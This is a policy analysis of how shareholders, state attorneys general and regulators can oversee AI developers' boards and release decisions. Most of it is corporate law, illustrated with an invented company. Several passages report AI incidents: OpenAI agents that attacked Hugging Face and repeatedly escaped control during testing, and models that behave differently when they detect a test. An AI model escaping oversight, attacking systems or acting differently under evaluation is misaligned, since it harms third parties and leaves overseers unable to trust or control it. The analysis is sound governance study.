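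These reasons apply to what directors read and said, but much less to when they received a report and whether they voted on it. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, announced with its new model that its safety committee had received the test results on 20 May, voted on 27 May to delay the launch until engineers had repaired the biology filters, and approved the release on 9 July after new tests. The public would learn that the committee had seen the evidence before the launch and that its decision had delayed it, while an attacker would learn nothing useful about the filters.

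Larkfield would have to publish such a statement for every major model, including those the committee never discussed. Otherwise it could mention the committee only when doing so made the company look careful. If the committee had stopped a model the public did not know about, Larkfield could reasonably wait six months before disclosing it, to avoid revealing its product plans.

Vote counts are harder to publish. OpenAI's SSC has five publicly known members, and one of them, Paul Christiano, is known for his public warnings about AI. If the committee announced a 4–1 vote for release, many readers would assume he had dissented. The committee could instead publish the result and any conditions without the count.

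The US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, which Anthropic trustee Ben Bernanke used to lead, discloses much more. It names dissenters when it announces a decision, publishes minutes three weeks later, and releases full transcripts after about five years. An AI company could not copy this exactly, because central bankers are public officials and their records contain nothing that would help someone make a pathogen. But it is possible to keep a discussion private while a decision is sensitive and still let people examine it later.

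A company that considered even the dates too sensitive could let an outside reviewer read the minutes in confidence. METR's November terms would work well here: the company could remove confidential details, and the reviewer could disclose whether the redactions mattered to the conclusions. The reviewer could then confirm that the directors had set a condition before a launch and that management had met it, without describing the weakness that had worried the directors.

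## What shareholders can do

Shareholders can demand some of a board's documents, vote on its directors and sue them, all without the company's agreement. Some of these rights cost very little to use, but most take months or years, and at Alphabet and Anthropic the founders can outvote all other shareholders.

### Votes on AI oversight

Shareholders need only a small stake to get a proposal onto the ballot of a large US company. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule for the 2026 meetings, a shareholder needed $2,000 worth of shares held for three years, or $25,000 worth held for one. These proposals are normally requests, so the board can refuse them even if a majority votes in favour.

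In June 2026 SHARE, the Canadian shareholder association, asked Alphabet's board on behalf of the United Church of Canada's pension plan to add AI to the Audit Committee's charter. PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, an entry in the investor network's database, reproduces the text. The proposal covered AI risks to "the human rights of users and other stakeholders" and would have required the committee to discuss important AI matters with the full board, but it would not have given any director a vote on a release.

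Alphabet's board replied that it already had technical depth and had recently created a Risk and Compliance Committee. The proposal received 3.73% of the vote, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by the data company sec-api.io. The table compares this result with those of three other proposals on the same ballot, and shows estimated results without the votes of the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin.

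| Proposal | Lead proponent | Board's reply | Support | Without Page and Brin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add AI to the Audit Committee's charter | SHARE | The board has the expertise and a new risk committee | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | Vancity Investment Management | Alphabet's AI Principles already reduce the risk | 9.3% | 23.4% |
| Report on oversight of AI training data | National Legal and Policy Center | Existing frameworks are comprehensive | 12.2% | 30.9% |
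| Give every share one vote | NorthStar and Mercy Investment | The current structure gives Alphabet flexibility | 31.1% | 78.6% |

The last column assumes that Page and Brin cast all their votes against. They held 52.7% of Alphabet's 14.18 billion votes, or about 7.47 billion. Subtracting those from the 12.37 billion votes cast leaves 4.90 billion, and the 461 million votes for SHARE's proposal are 9.4% of that. The sec-api.io analysis excludes all shares that carry ten votes each, including those of other insiders, and gets 11.5%.

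On these figures, the founders cast about 60% of the votes counted. If every other voter had backed SHARE's proposal, it would still have lost, with just under 40%. But about nine in ten of the other votes did not support it either, so the founders' votes don't explain why it did so badly. Outside shareholders will vote against Alphabet's board when they care enough about an issue, as they did on equal voting rights.

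Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) suggests that investors are reluctant to override a board unless the proponent has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. They may also have worried about adding work to overloaded audit committees. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026.

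Because SHARE's proposal got so few votes, Alphabet could also keep the same subject off its ballot for about three years. A company can do this when a proposal gets less than 5% on its first vote, or misses the higher thresholds for later votes.

Amazon's shareholders have also rejected AI proposals. In 2025 they voted down a proposal, opposed by the board, for stronger board oversight of AI's risks to human rights, according to GeekWire. In 2026 a proposal for an AI advisory council focused on workers won 0.001% of the vote, by Glass Lewis' count. Amazon had also asked to exclude twelve proposals on various subjects from the ballot in 2025, and SEC staff agreed to five. The SEC stopped reviewing these requests for the 2026 season, and none of the seven proposals that Amazon wanted to exclude that year reached a vote.

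Microsoft already has a board committee whose charter covers responsible AI, so a shareholder proposal there would have to go further to make a difference. It could, for example, ask that directors receive dangerous test results before a release.

The sec-api.io analysis suggests that SHARE's proposal prompted Alphabet to create the risk committee before the vote. SHARE attributes the committee to the settlement of the competition lawsuit. SHARE's account is more believable because it had an incentive to claim the credit.

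Shareholders can also vote against directors. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chair, won 85% of the vote in 2026, but only an estimated 54% excluding shares that carry ten votes each. Those who voted against him may have had many reasons besides AI.

At Anthropic, the founders' special share carries 50.1% of general votes, so they could defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supported. Public shareholders have even less say over the directors whom the trust chooses. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the trust nominates the director for its fourth seat, who may hold the deciding vote, but that the appointment also needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. The trust can therefore fill only three of the seven seats on its own.

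Even a successful proposal would come too late to affect a particular model's release. Suppose a shareholder in Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, hears about the biology results in April. That spring's ballot has probably closed to new proposals, so the vote would be about a year later. Shareholders would do better to ask for a permanent rule, such as ten days' notice to a board committee before any release of this kind.

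### The duty to monitor

Shareholders who think directors neglected a danger can sue them on the company's behalf. Any damages go to the company. The shareholders' lawyers usually work for a share of what they recover, so the shareholders risk little money.

In Delaware, this kind of claim comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into payments to doctors for referring patients. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for getting important information to them. He also called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court turned his reasoning into a test. Directors are liable if they made no attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously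 ignored it. Either way, the plaintiff has to show bad faith, not just carelessness.

Few of these suits got far until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Three people had died in a listeria outbreak linked to ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. Managers had received worrying hygiene reports, but the board's minutes did not show that directors had discussed them. Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety and did not require managers to report on it. The company argued that it had followed the food regulations, but the Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed. The court reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and that the directors had to make some effort to monitor it themselves. The case later settled for $60 million.

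The Boeing case of 2021 involved both kinds of failure. Two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the Audit Committee, which handled risk in general, didn't regularly discuss safety. The Delaware Court of Chancery let shareholders pursue claims that the directors had no proper reporting system and that they had ignored the warning from the first crash, treating it as a public relations problem while the aircraft kept flying. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

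At Alphabet, several board committees share responsibility for AI but no committee's charter mentions it, which is similar in some ways to Boeing's arrangements before the crashes. Accepting SHARE's proposal might therefore have given Alphabet's directors more protection from lawsuits. Amazon's framework doesn't mention the board, although the directors may get reports in other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a board committee for safety, so a plaintiff would find it hard to argue that either company had made no attempt at oversight.

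A report to the board can help a plaintiff even if no director acts on it. Suppose Larkfield's directors receive the memo of 20 May, which describes four successful attacks on the filters, and never discuss it. Larkfield releases the model on 1 June, and someone uses it to make a pathogen. The plaintiff can then show that the directors had the warning twelve days before the launch. Without the memo, the plaintiff would have to argue that Larkfield had no reporting system, and the directors could defeat that claim by pointing to their quarterly safety briefings.

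Directors who read the memo, questioned the chief executive and still voted for the launch would be in a much better legal position, because courts rarely punish directors for a bad business decision. The duty to monitor gives directors a good reason to look at the evidence but doesn't determine how much risk they should accept. It might also lead a nervous board to prefer vague summaries, such as "the filters held in 92% of attempts", because these look less like warnings afterwards.

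Most suits fail early. Before plaintiffs can obtain internal emails through the lawsuit, they usually have to give detailed reasons to think that at least half the current directors could not judge the claim impartially, for instance because those directors themselves face a serious risk of liability. They also have to show that the company suffered a loss. If an attack with Larkfield's model killed thousands of people but Larkfield owed the victims nothing, the damages could be small.

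The successful suits also came after people had died. Boeing's shareholders won their ruling almost three years after the first crash. The prospect of such a suit could still make directors more careful beforehand. It could do the same for officers, because the Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that they owe a similar duty. It is hard to know how much this deters anyone, especially when insurers pay.

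These are Delaware cases. Microsoft is a Washington State corporation, and courts there may follow Delaware's reasoning but don't have to.

### Whether frontier risk is mission critical

No Delaware court is known to have decided whether the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe is "mission critical" for a developer. There seems to be a strong case that it is for Anthropic, which sells little besides its models. Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, argues that the company's real product for banks, insurers and drugmakers is trust and predictability. Anthropic could lose that trust after a disaster, much as Blue Bell lost customers after its listeria contamination.

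Anthropic's share filing would also help a plaintiff, because directors would find it hard to claim later that they didn't know about the risks it discloses. As Gadinis points out, the company warns investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that it does not monitor all its deployments, and that it may lose visibility into its own processes as Claude writes most of its code.

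Directors of Amazon or Alphabet would have only a limited defence in arguing that frontier models are just one part of a very large business. Boeing also made military and space equipment, and its directors still had to monitor the safety of its airliners.

A better defence is that the duty to monitor is mainly about obeying the law. Russian hackers used SolarWinds software to break into the systems of the company's customers, a breach discovered in 2020. Shareholders sued the directors, but the Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022, even though cybersecurity was vital to the business. The plaintiffs had not shown that SolarWinds broke any law on cybersecurity or that its directors acted in bad faith, even if the directors' oversight was poor. Misuse of an AI model would often be similar, because a criminal outsider would do the harm through the company's product.

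Food and aircraft makers have long had to follow detailed safety laws. AI developers have far fewer, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires the largest to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Suppose Larkfield's framework rules out any release if testers defeat the filters more than once in fifty attempts. If the directors knew testers had succeeded four times and let the launch go ahead, a plaintiff could accuse them of knowingly letting the company break the law, which is a much stronger claim than bad judgment. A developer with a vague framework would be safer from such a suit, which unfortunately gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

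### Inspecting the board's papers

Section 220 of Delaware's corporate law lets any stockholder, even one with a single share, inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible misconduct that the stockholder has a credible basis for suspecting. The plaintiffs against Blue Bell and Boeing used it to learn what the minutes contained, and Boeing handed over more than 600,000 pages.

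Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Stockholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want with "reasonable particularity", and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. The amended law lists what they can normally get, mainly formal documents such as charters, minutes and certain board papers. Before the change, courts had sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails as well. A stockholder who wants anything outside the list must now show a compelling need and prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the specific record is essential. If a company has kept no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

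The list includes material that a board or committee received "in connection with actions taken" by it. If Anthropic's directors vote on a Risk Report because it relies heavily on marginal risk, the report is clearly connected with an action. But if they only receive a report that the chief executive has already approved, Anthropic could argue that they took no action and that the report is not on the list. Stockholders might then be able to get reports more easily in the rare cases when directors vote than in the ordinary cases when they do not.

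OpenAI's structure creates another obstacle because its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, while investors own shares in the operating company. Their right to inspect records covers the operating company and, in some cases, its subsidiaries, but not the committee of its nonprofit parent.

A company has five business days to answer a demand before the shareholder can go to court. Even a fairly quick case takes months, so a Larkfield shareholder who made a demand on 20 May would not see the minutes before 1 June. The company can also insist on confidentiality. An investor might therefore learn that the directors never discussed the filters but be unable to tell the public, at least until the evidence appeared in a lawsuit.

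### Enforcing a public purpose

Stockholders of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can also sue to enforce its directors' duty to balance profit with the public's interests. Under the Delaware Code, plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

Anthropic's shares closed at $97 on their first day of trading, 19 November 2026, which valued the company at $1.3 trillion, as Bhuiyan (2026) reported in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*. Two per cent of that is $26 billion, which is 13,000 times the alternative of $2 million, or about 20,600 shares. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, gave a valuation of $1.5 trillion at a lower share price, probably because it included shares that Anthropic had promised but not yet issued. The $2 million test applies at either valuation.

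Plaintiffs can pool their shares, so a thousand people with 21 shares each would qualify. A safety charity that invested $2 million of its savings in Anthropic would also qualify, and it would still own the shares after the suit. The threshold applies on the day they file, so a group that only just meets it could lose its right to sue if the share price falls before then.

Someone suing on the company's behalf must also have owned shares at the time of the decision they are challenging. People who first bought shares in the November offering could not bring such a suit over the release of Claude Fable 5.2 ten days earlier. OpenAI's operating company is not listed, so only the 2% test applies there. Only the nonprofit, which owns 26% according to Stokel-Walker, and a few large investors meet it.

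The agreement behind Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is much harder to enforce. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that outside investors must hold 10% of the eligible votes, excluding the founders' special share, for at least a year and throughout the lawsuit. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can also enforce it.

| Action by an Anthropic stockholder | Minimum holding | Value at $97 a share |
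|---|---|---|
| Demand records, or sue over a failure to monitor | One share | $97 |
| Sue over the balance of interests | Shares worth $2 million | $2 million |
| Enforce the trust agreement | 10% of eligible votes for a year | Up to $130 billion |

Anthropic (2026) reported that 1.127 billion shares, roughly 8% of the company, were sold in the offering. Almost all the buyers might have to join together, and wait until November 2027, to sue the trust if it failed to act. A few of the large earlier investors could sue sooner.

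Shareholders with $2 million of stock could easily bring a suit, but they would probably lose, because the law protects almost any informed and disinterested decision by a PBC's directors. A director's ownership of company stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who gets the balance of interests wrong has not acted in bad faith or disloyally. This matters because a Delaware company's charter can protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty.

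The Court of Chancery applied this protection in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* in July 2026. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, had run short of cash, and two of its largest lenders gained control through a rescue deal. Stockholders sued the directors who had negotiated it. Morrison Foerster (2026) reported that the court dismissed the complaint permanently because the plaintiffs could not overcome the statutory protection. Directors of an ordinary company must usually seek the best price when they sell control, but the court held that this duty does not apply to a PBC.

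Delaware courts examine sales of control most closely, so directors can probably expect even more freedom over a product release. The judge did suggest that a stricter "PBC enhanced scrutiny" might apply to sales but, according to Reed Smith, did not explain what it would involve. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, concluded that informed and disinterested PBC boards should have "significant protection and flexibility". Its authors are from Wilson Sonsini, one of the law firms named on Anthropic's share filing, but the outcome supports their reading.

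An investor who lost money because Anthropic held back a profitable model could bring the same claim, and would face the same difficulty.

Plaintiffs' best argument is that the directors' decision was not "informed." If Larkfield were a listed PBC and its directors voted for the launch without asking for the biology results, they might lose the protection. If management released the model without a board vote, plaintiffs could argue that there was no board decision to protect, but they might have to prove a failure to monitor instead.

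This is also the only shareholder lawsuit that could, in theory, stop a release in time. The Court of Chancery can hear an urgent case within days and order a company to delay the release. But the plaintiffs would need to know about the launch and the weak filters beforehand, and to persuade a judge that they were likely to win. Larkfield's shareholders probably wouldn't know about either on 20 May, because the memo was confidential.

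### A delay that costs revenue

Investors can also press a company, before a crisis, to make sure its board could say no to a launch despite the lost revenue. Sharma, who works on international AI standards, tells them to ask who could make the company miss a revenue target. He argues that a safety promise means little if the person who wants a delay has to overcome a chief executive and a sales team whose targets depend on the launch.

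Sharma wants boards to specify who can pause a release, what evidence triggers the pause and what must change before work resumes. Anyone who overrides a pause would have to record the reasons before the release. Before the board approves a launch, the finance chief would work out the cost of a 90-day delay, including computing bills, promises to customers and the effect on executives' pay. Sharma also wants boards to set in advance the consequences for managers who bypass a safeguard.

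The 90-day exercise could show directors how much a delay would cost. If a six-week delay cost Larkfield $200 million, and that were a third of its annual revenue, a 90-day delay at the same rate would cost about $430 million, or more than 70% of annual revenue. Directors who first saw that number in the week of the launch would find it very hard to vote for a delay. If they saw it a year earlier, they could keep more cash in reserve or avoid promising customers a launch date.

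In a letter in Anthropic's share filing, quoted by Gadinis, the founders say they held back their most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". This is evidence that management will sometimes accept a loss. Sharma's test addresses cases where management refuses, and it would be especially useful at Anthropic, where some of Google's funding can depend on undisclosed revenue targets.

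## What attorneys general and regulators can do

Public authorities have legal powers that shareholders lack, but most can use them only against companies, not their directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have more direct power over OpenAI's board, because the directors on its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) run a charity.

### Why a charity answers to the state

A charity has no owners. Its directors hold its assets for a public purpose, and donors usually give up any say over a gift once they make it. If directors used the assets for something else, hardly anyone could challenge them in court, so US states make this the attorney general's job. The Delaware Department of Justice describes its attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

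OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with operations and assets in California. In the October 2025 agreement, California Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on a state law that also covers charities incorporated elsewhere. The law makes him primarily responsible for ensuring that charities follow their founding documents and for protecting their assets. Control of the operating company is one of the nonprofit's most valuable assets, so the attorneys general of both states had grounds to object if the nonprofit gave that control away.

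OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The company changed the plan after pressure from Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings. Jennings spent a year on her review and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. This is the clearest known case of public authorities changing who controls a frontier developer.

Neither of them has comparable power over the other four companies, which are not charities. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also serves a public purpose, but only insiders and large stockholders are known to have a right to enforce it.

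### What the two states can demand

The California agreement contains most of the published rights.

| Matter | What California's attorney general gets |
|---|---|
| A change of control of the operating company, or of its mission | 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents |
| Weakening the nonprofit's right to choose the company's directors | The same |
| Moving either headquarters out of California | The same |
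| A material change to the SSC's authority | Advance notice, with no set period |
| The contract that gives the SSC its approval right | A copy, and copies of material amendments |
| General oversight | Meetings with nonprofit directors twice a year and with senior company staff every quarter |
| Release of a model | Nothing specific |

For the first three matters, the 21 days do not start until OpenAI has handed over all the material facts. Bonta can also hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. Delaware secured advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", but its published summary does not give a number of days.

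These rights entitle the two attorneys general to notice, but OpenAI does not need consent from either. They are stronger than most notification rights because an attorney general who objects can sue. A San Francisco court handles disputes under the California agreement, and neither side can end that agreement alone.

Bonta's copy of the unpublished SSC contract could be especially useful. OpenAI promised to supply one promptly. If it did, lawyers in his office have had about a year to check whether the contract requires the committee's consent before a release.

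The attorney general's options after a dangerous release depend on what the committee did. If management released a model that the committee had halted, he could go to court and argue that OpenAI had broken the agreement. If the committee had seen the evidence and allowed the release, OpenAI would not have broken the agreement. He would then have to persuade a judge that the directors had neglected their duty to the charity's mission, and they could answer that they had weighed the risks and reached a different view.

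Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen doubted from the start that OpenAI's nonprofit would restrain the business. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the company. The attorneys general can protect the nonprofit's right to overrule the company, but its directors must still be willing to use that right.

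### How they have used their powers

Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI's board in September 2025, after deaths that followed long conversations with ChatGPT. They told the directors that safe deployment "will be required and enforced by our respective offices", according to MLex, a regulatory news service.

They had occasion to act on that warning in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, on 30 September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Jennings also served a subpoena, as Baker reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

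On 16 November California sued OpenAI's nonprofit and its operating company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives the state's account of the attack, which lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in an environment it knew to be flawed, and for several weeks missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face and later told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

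The complaint names no director. On the complaint's first page, the state relies on its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, which it could use against any company. The suit therefore does not seem to rest mainly on Bonta's role as supervisor of the charity. Neither attorney general is publicly known to have gone to court over the October 2025 agreement.

Suing the nonprofit still lets the state investigate its board. OpenAI has described the SSC's oversight of the investigation after the attack, but not what the committee knew beforehand. If the case proceeds, the state can seek the committee's minutes and question its members under oath. The minutes and testimony could show whether anyone told the directors about the earlier escapes and, if so, what the directors did.

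Getting documents without a judge's help has been difficult. Bonta has the best published information rights over OpenAI of any official, yet he sued the company and complained that he lacked information. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had engaged constructively and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

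The penalties OpenAI faces in the suit could be small or very large. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so 80 violations would come to at most $200,000. But a court could count each misleading statement to each customer as a separate violation, which could make the total far higher. The injunction matters more for safety, because a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, regardless of what the directors had approved.

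Officials in other states have relied on consumer protection law. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that fifteen attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman on 3 August, asking OpenAI to stop prompting models to carry out complex attacks in internal tests until it could show that it could run such tests safely. The letter had no legal force, but the Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed it with a subpoena. The subpoena defines "OpenAI" to include the nonprofit and board members, so it covers directors' papers. It also requests the names of everyone who raised a safety concern, which might lead investigators to the right witnesses or make other employees less willing to speak up.

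Florida's Attorney General went further in a suit filed in June, seeking to hold Altman personally liable for harm to people in the state. Altman is a director, but Florida is suing him over his conduct as founder and chief executive.

### The warning about mission guardians

Some legal scholars think the nonprofit's directors already have too much freedom. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, study "mission guardians", people who can override investors to protect a company's purpose. Gioino (2026) reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that they found only three companies that had ever had such guardians: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

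When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and protected the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and state pension funds sold Unilever shares. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream. It later spun off its ice cream business.

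Fried and Reiter argue that the guardians hurt both the investors and their own cause, and that OpenAI's board did the same when it dismissed Altman in 2023. Altman is chief executive again. Three of the four directors who removed him have left the board, and several safety researchers have left the company.

Three companies are a small sample, and the cases differ. Unilever's shares fell by more than a fifth in six months, but it also made an unpopular bid for a large consumer health business during that time. The Ben & Jerry's dispute was about politics, not a dangerous product. Unilever did not have to answer to an attorney general before overriding the guardians, whereas OpenAI would have to notify two before weakening the nonprofit's control.

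The paper argues that Anthropic's arrangement is preferable because a supermajority of investors could abolish the trust. Fried expects that threat to make trustees back off before a conflict becomes destructive. Gioino's article appeared in June, before Anthropic's listing gave the founders a majority of general votes. That majority may have left other investors unable to use the threat without the founders' support.

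Fried and the attorneys general disagree about who should restrain the guardians. Fried wants investors to be able to remove them, because guardians without that check can do lasting damage. The attorneys general want to protect OpenAI's guardians from investors, who bear only part of the harm if a model causes a catastrophe. Both worries are reasonable, but a power that investors can remove whenever it costs them money does little to prevent a profitable but dangerous release.

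Fried also warned that the October 2025 agreement might not last. He said it "wouldn't surprise me" if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement should the nonprofit's control make it hard to sell shares at a good price. Within days, OpenAI took a step towards a listing by filing documents with US securities regulators.

OpenAI can't change the California agreement alone, so any change would depend on the officials in charge, who have economic as well as safety interests. Along with the safety terms, Bonta secured a promise to keep OpenAI's headquarters in California, and the agreement refers to thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year in economic benefit. A future attorney general might accept a weaker SSC to keep the company in the state, though the lawsuit makes such a deal less likely for now.

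### Musk's attempt to contest control

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, argued in court that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. He had a much stronger personal connection to the nonprofit than a ChatGPT user or a worried neighbour has. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026.

The trial still produced sworn testimony from former directors that Altman had misled them, but it gave Musk no say over OpenAI. He had also tried to buy control in February 2025, leading a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets that the board rejected. Shortly before the trial, OpenAI asked both attorneys general to investigate him, writing that he had tried to "wrest control of the nonprofit for his personal gain", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

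Another private suit might succeed where this one failed, but even getting this far took a lot of money and a close connection to the charity. That leaves the attorneys general as the only realistic outside enforcers of the charity's purpose.

### State laws on frontier developers

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to every large developer, whether or not it is a charity. Its heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. Among other things, the framework must explain how the company reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally, and which governance practices ensure that staff carry this out.

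A company could meet these requirements with a committee of managers. The law involves the board only through employee reports. Large developers must give employees an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law, and must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director accused of wrongdoing does not receive the report about them.

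At Larkfield, the invented company whose biology filters failed four times in fifty, an engineer could use this channel on 20 May. If the directors had received their last quarterly batch of reports at the end of April, the company could lawfully wait until late July to give them the engineer's report, almost two months after the launch on 1 June. The engineer could also go to the attorney general, because the law bars retaliation against employees who do.

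Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, with summaries of their risk assessments and any outside testers' role. They must also tell the state's emergency services office about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers don't have to say in any of these documents whether directors saw the evidence or voted.

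Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under these rules, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, a six-week delay would cost Larkfield $200 million, so the maximum penalty equals the cost of about five hours of delay. A chief executive who cared only about money would pay the penalty rather than delay. The more serious threat is an injunction, which the attorney general could ask a judge for under the Unfair Competition Law by treating a broken framework as an unlawful business practice.

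New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

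The bill that New York's legislature first passed went much further. It would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set penalties of up to $30 million. The ban would have given the state a direct legal ground for stopping a release, but the amendments removed it. The final law, like California's, lets the developer decide whether to release a model.

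### The European Union

The EU has the strongest powers that apply to all five companies. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning severe harms that could spread across society. All five companies have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body oversees the risk management process. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks from their work. At least one executive who runs neither supports and monitors the process. Someone such as the head of internal audit checks whether the process is adequate and reports to the overseeing body.

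This separation addresses a weakness in several of the companies' frameworks, under which the executives who want to launch a model also control what directors hear about it. Signatories must also give each role enough staff, money and access to information. But the Code doesn't require the overseeing body to approve a release. Google's sentence about defining responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" closely follows the Code's wording but doesn't name who holds those responsibilities.

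Signatories to the Code send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, around the time they put the model on the EU market. In it they must justify accepting the remaining risks and describe how they decided to go ahead. An official could therefore see whether a board committee took part, although the public might not.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these developers. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require stronger safeguards, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company that refuses these demands or breaks its duties under the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $400 billion, 3% is $12 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for one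 violation.

The Commission can use these powers against a company, but it can't dismiss a director or make a board hold a vote. A breach of the Code carries no fine unless the company has also broken the Act. Developers don't need a licence before launching a model, so an order to withdraw one would normally come after Europeans had started using it.

### Washington's voluntary accord and the Federal Trade Commission

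Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. Instead, the Trump administration and leading developers signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026, a set of commitments that Duball describes as nonbinding in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six.

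Neither Duball nor Reuters specifies whether the auditors will report to directors or to management. A board would learn less from the auditors if the chief executive hired them and decided whether to renew their contract than if a board committee hired them. The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the companies must have auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, acknowledged that companies would have to make the commitments more specific.

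Auditors also need employees who are free to talk to them. Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees accused of sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One had been the contact for METR and Redwood Research, which were reviewing the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. It may have had good grounds, but other employees could well become more careful about what they tell an auditor.

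The Accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could argue that a broken public promise had misled customers. For a first deception it can usually obtain only an order to stop, with fines if the company later breaks the order. The FTC is already investigating. Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, reported the agency's demands for records, and Axios reported later in October that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives.

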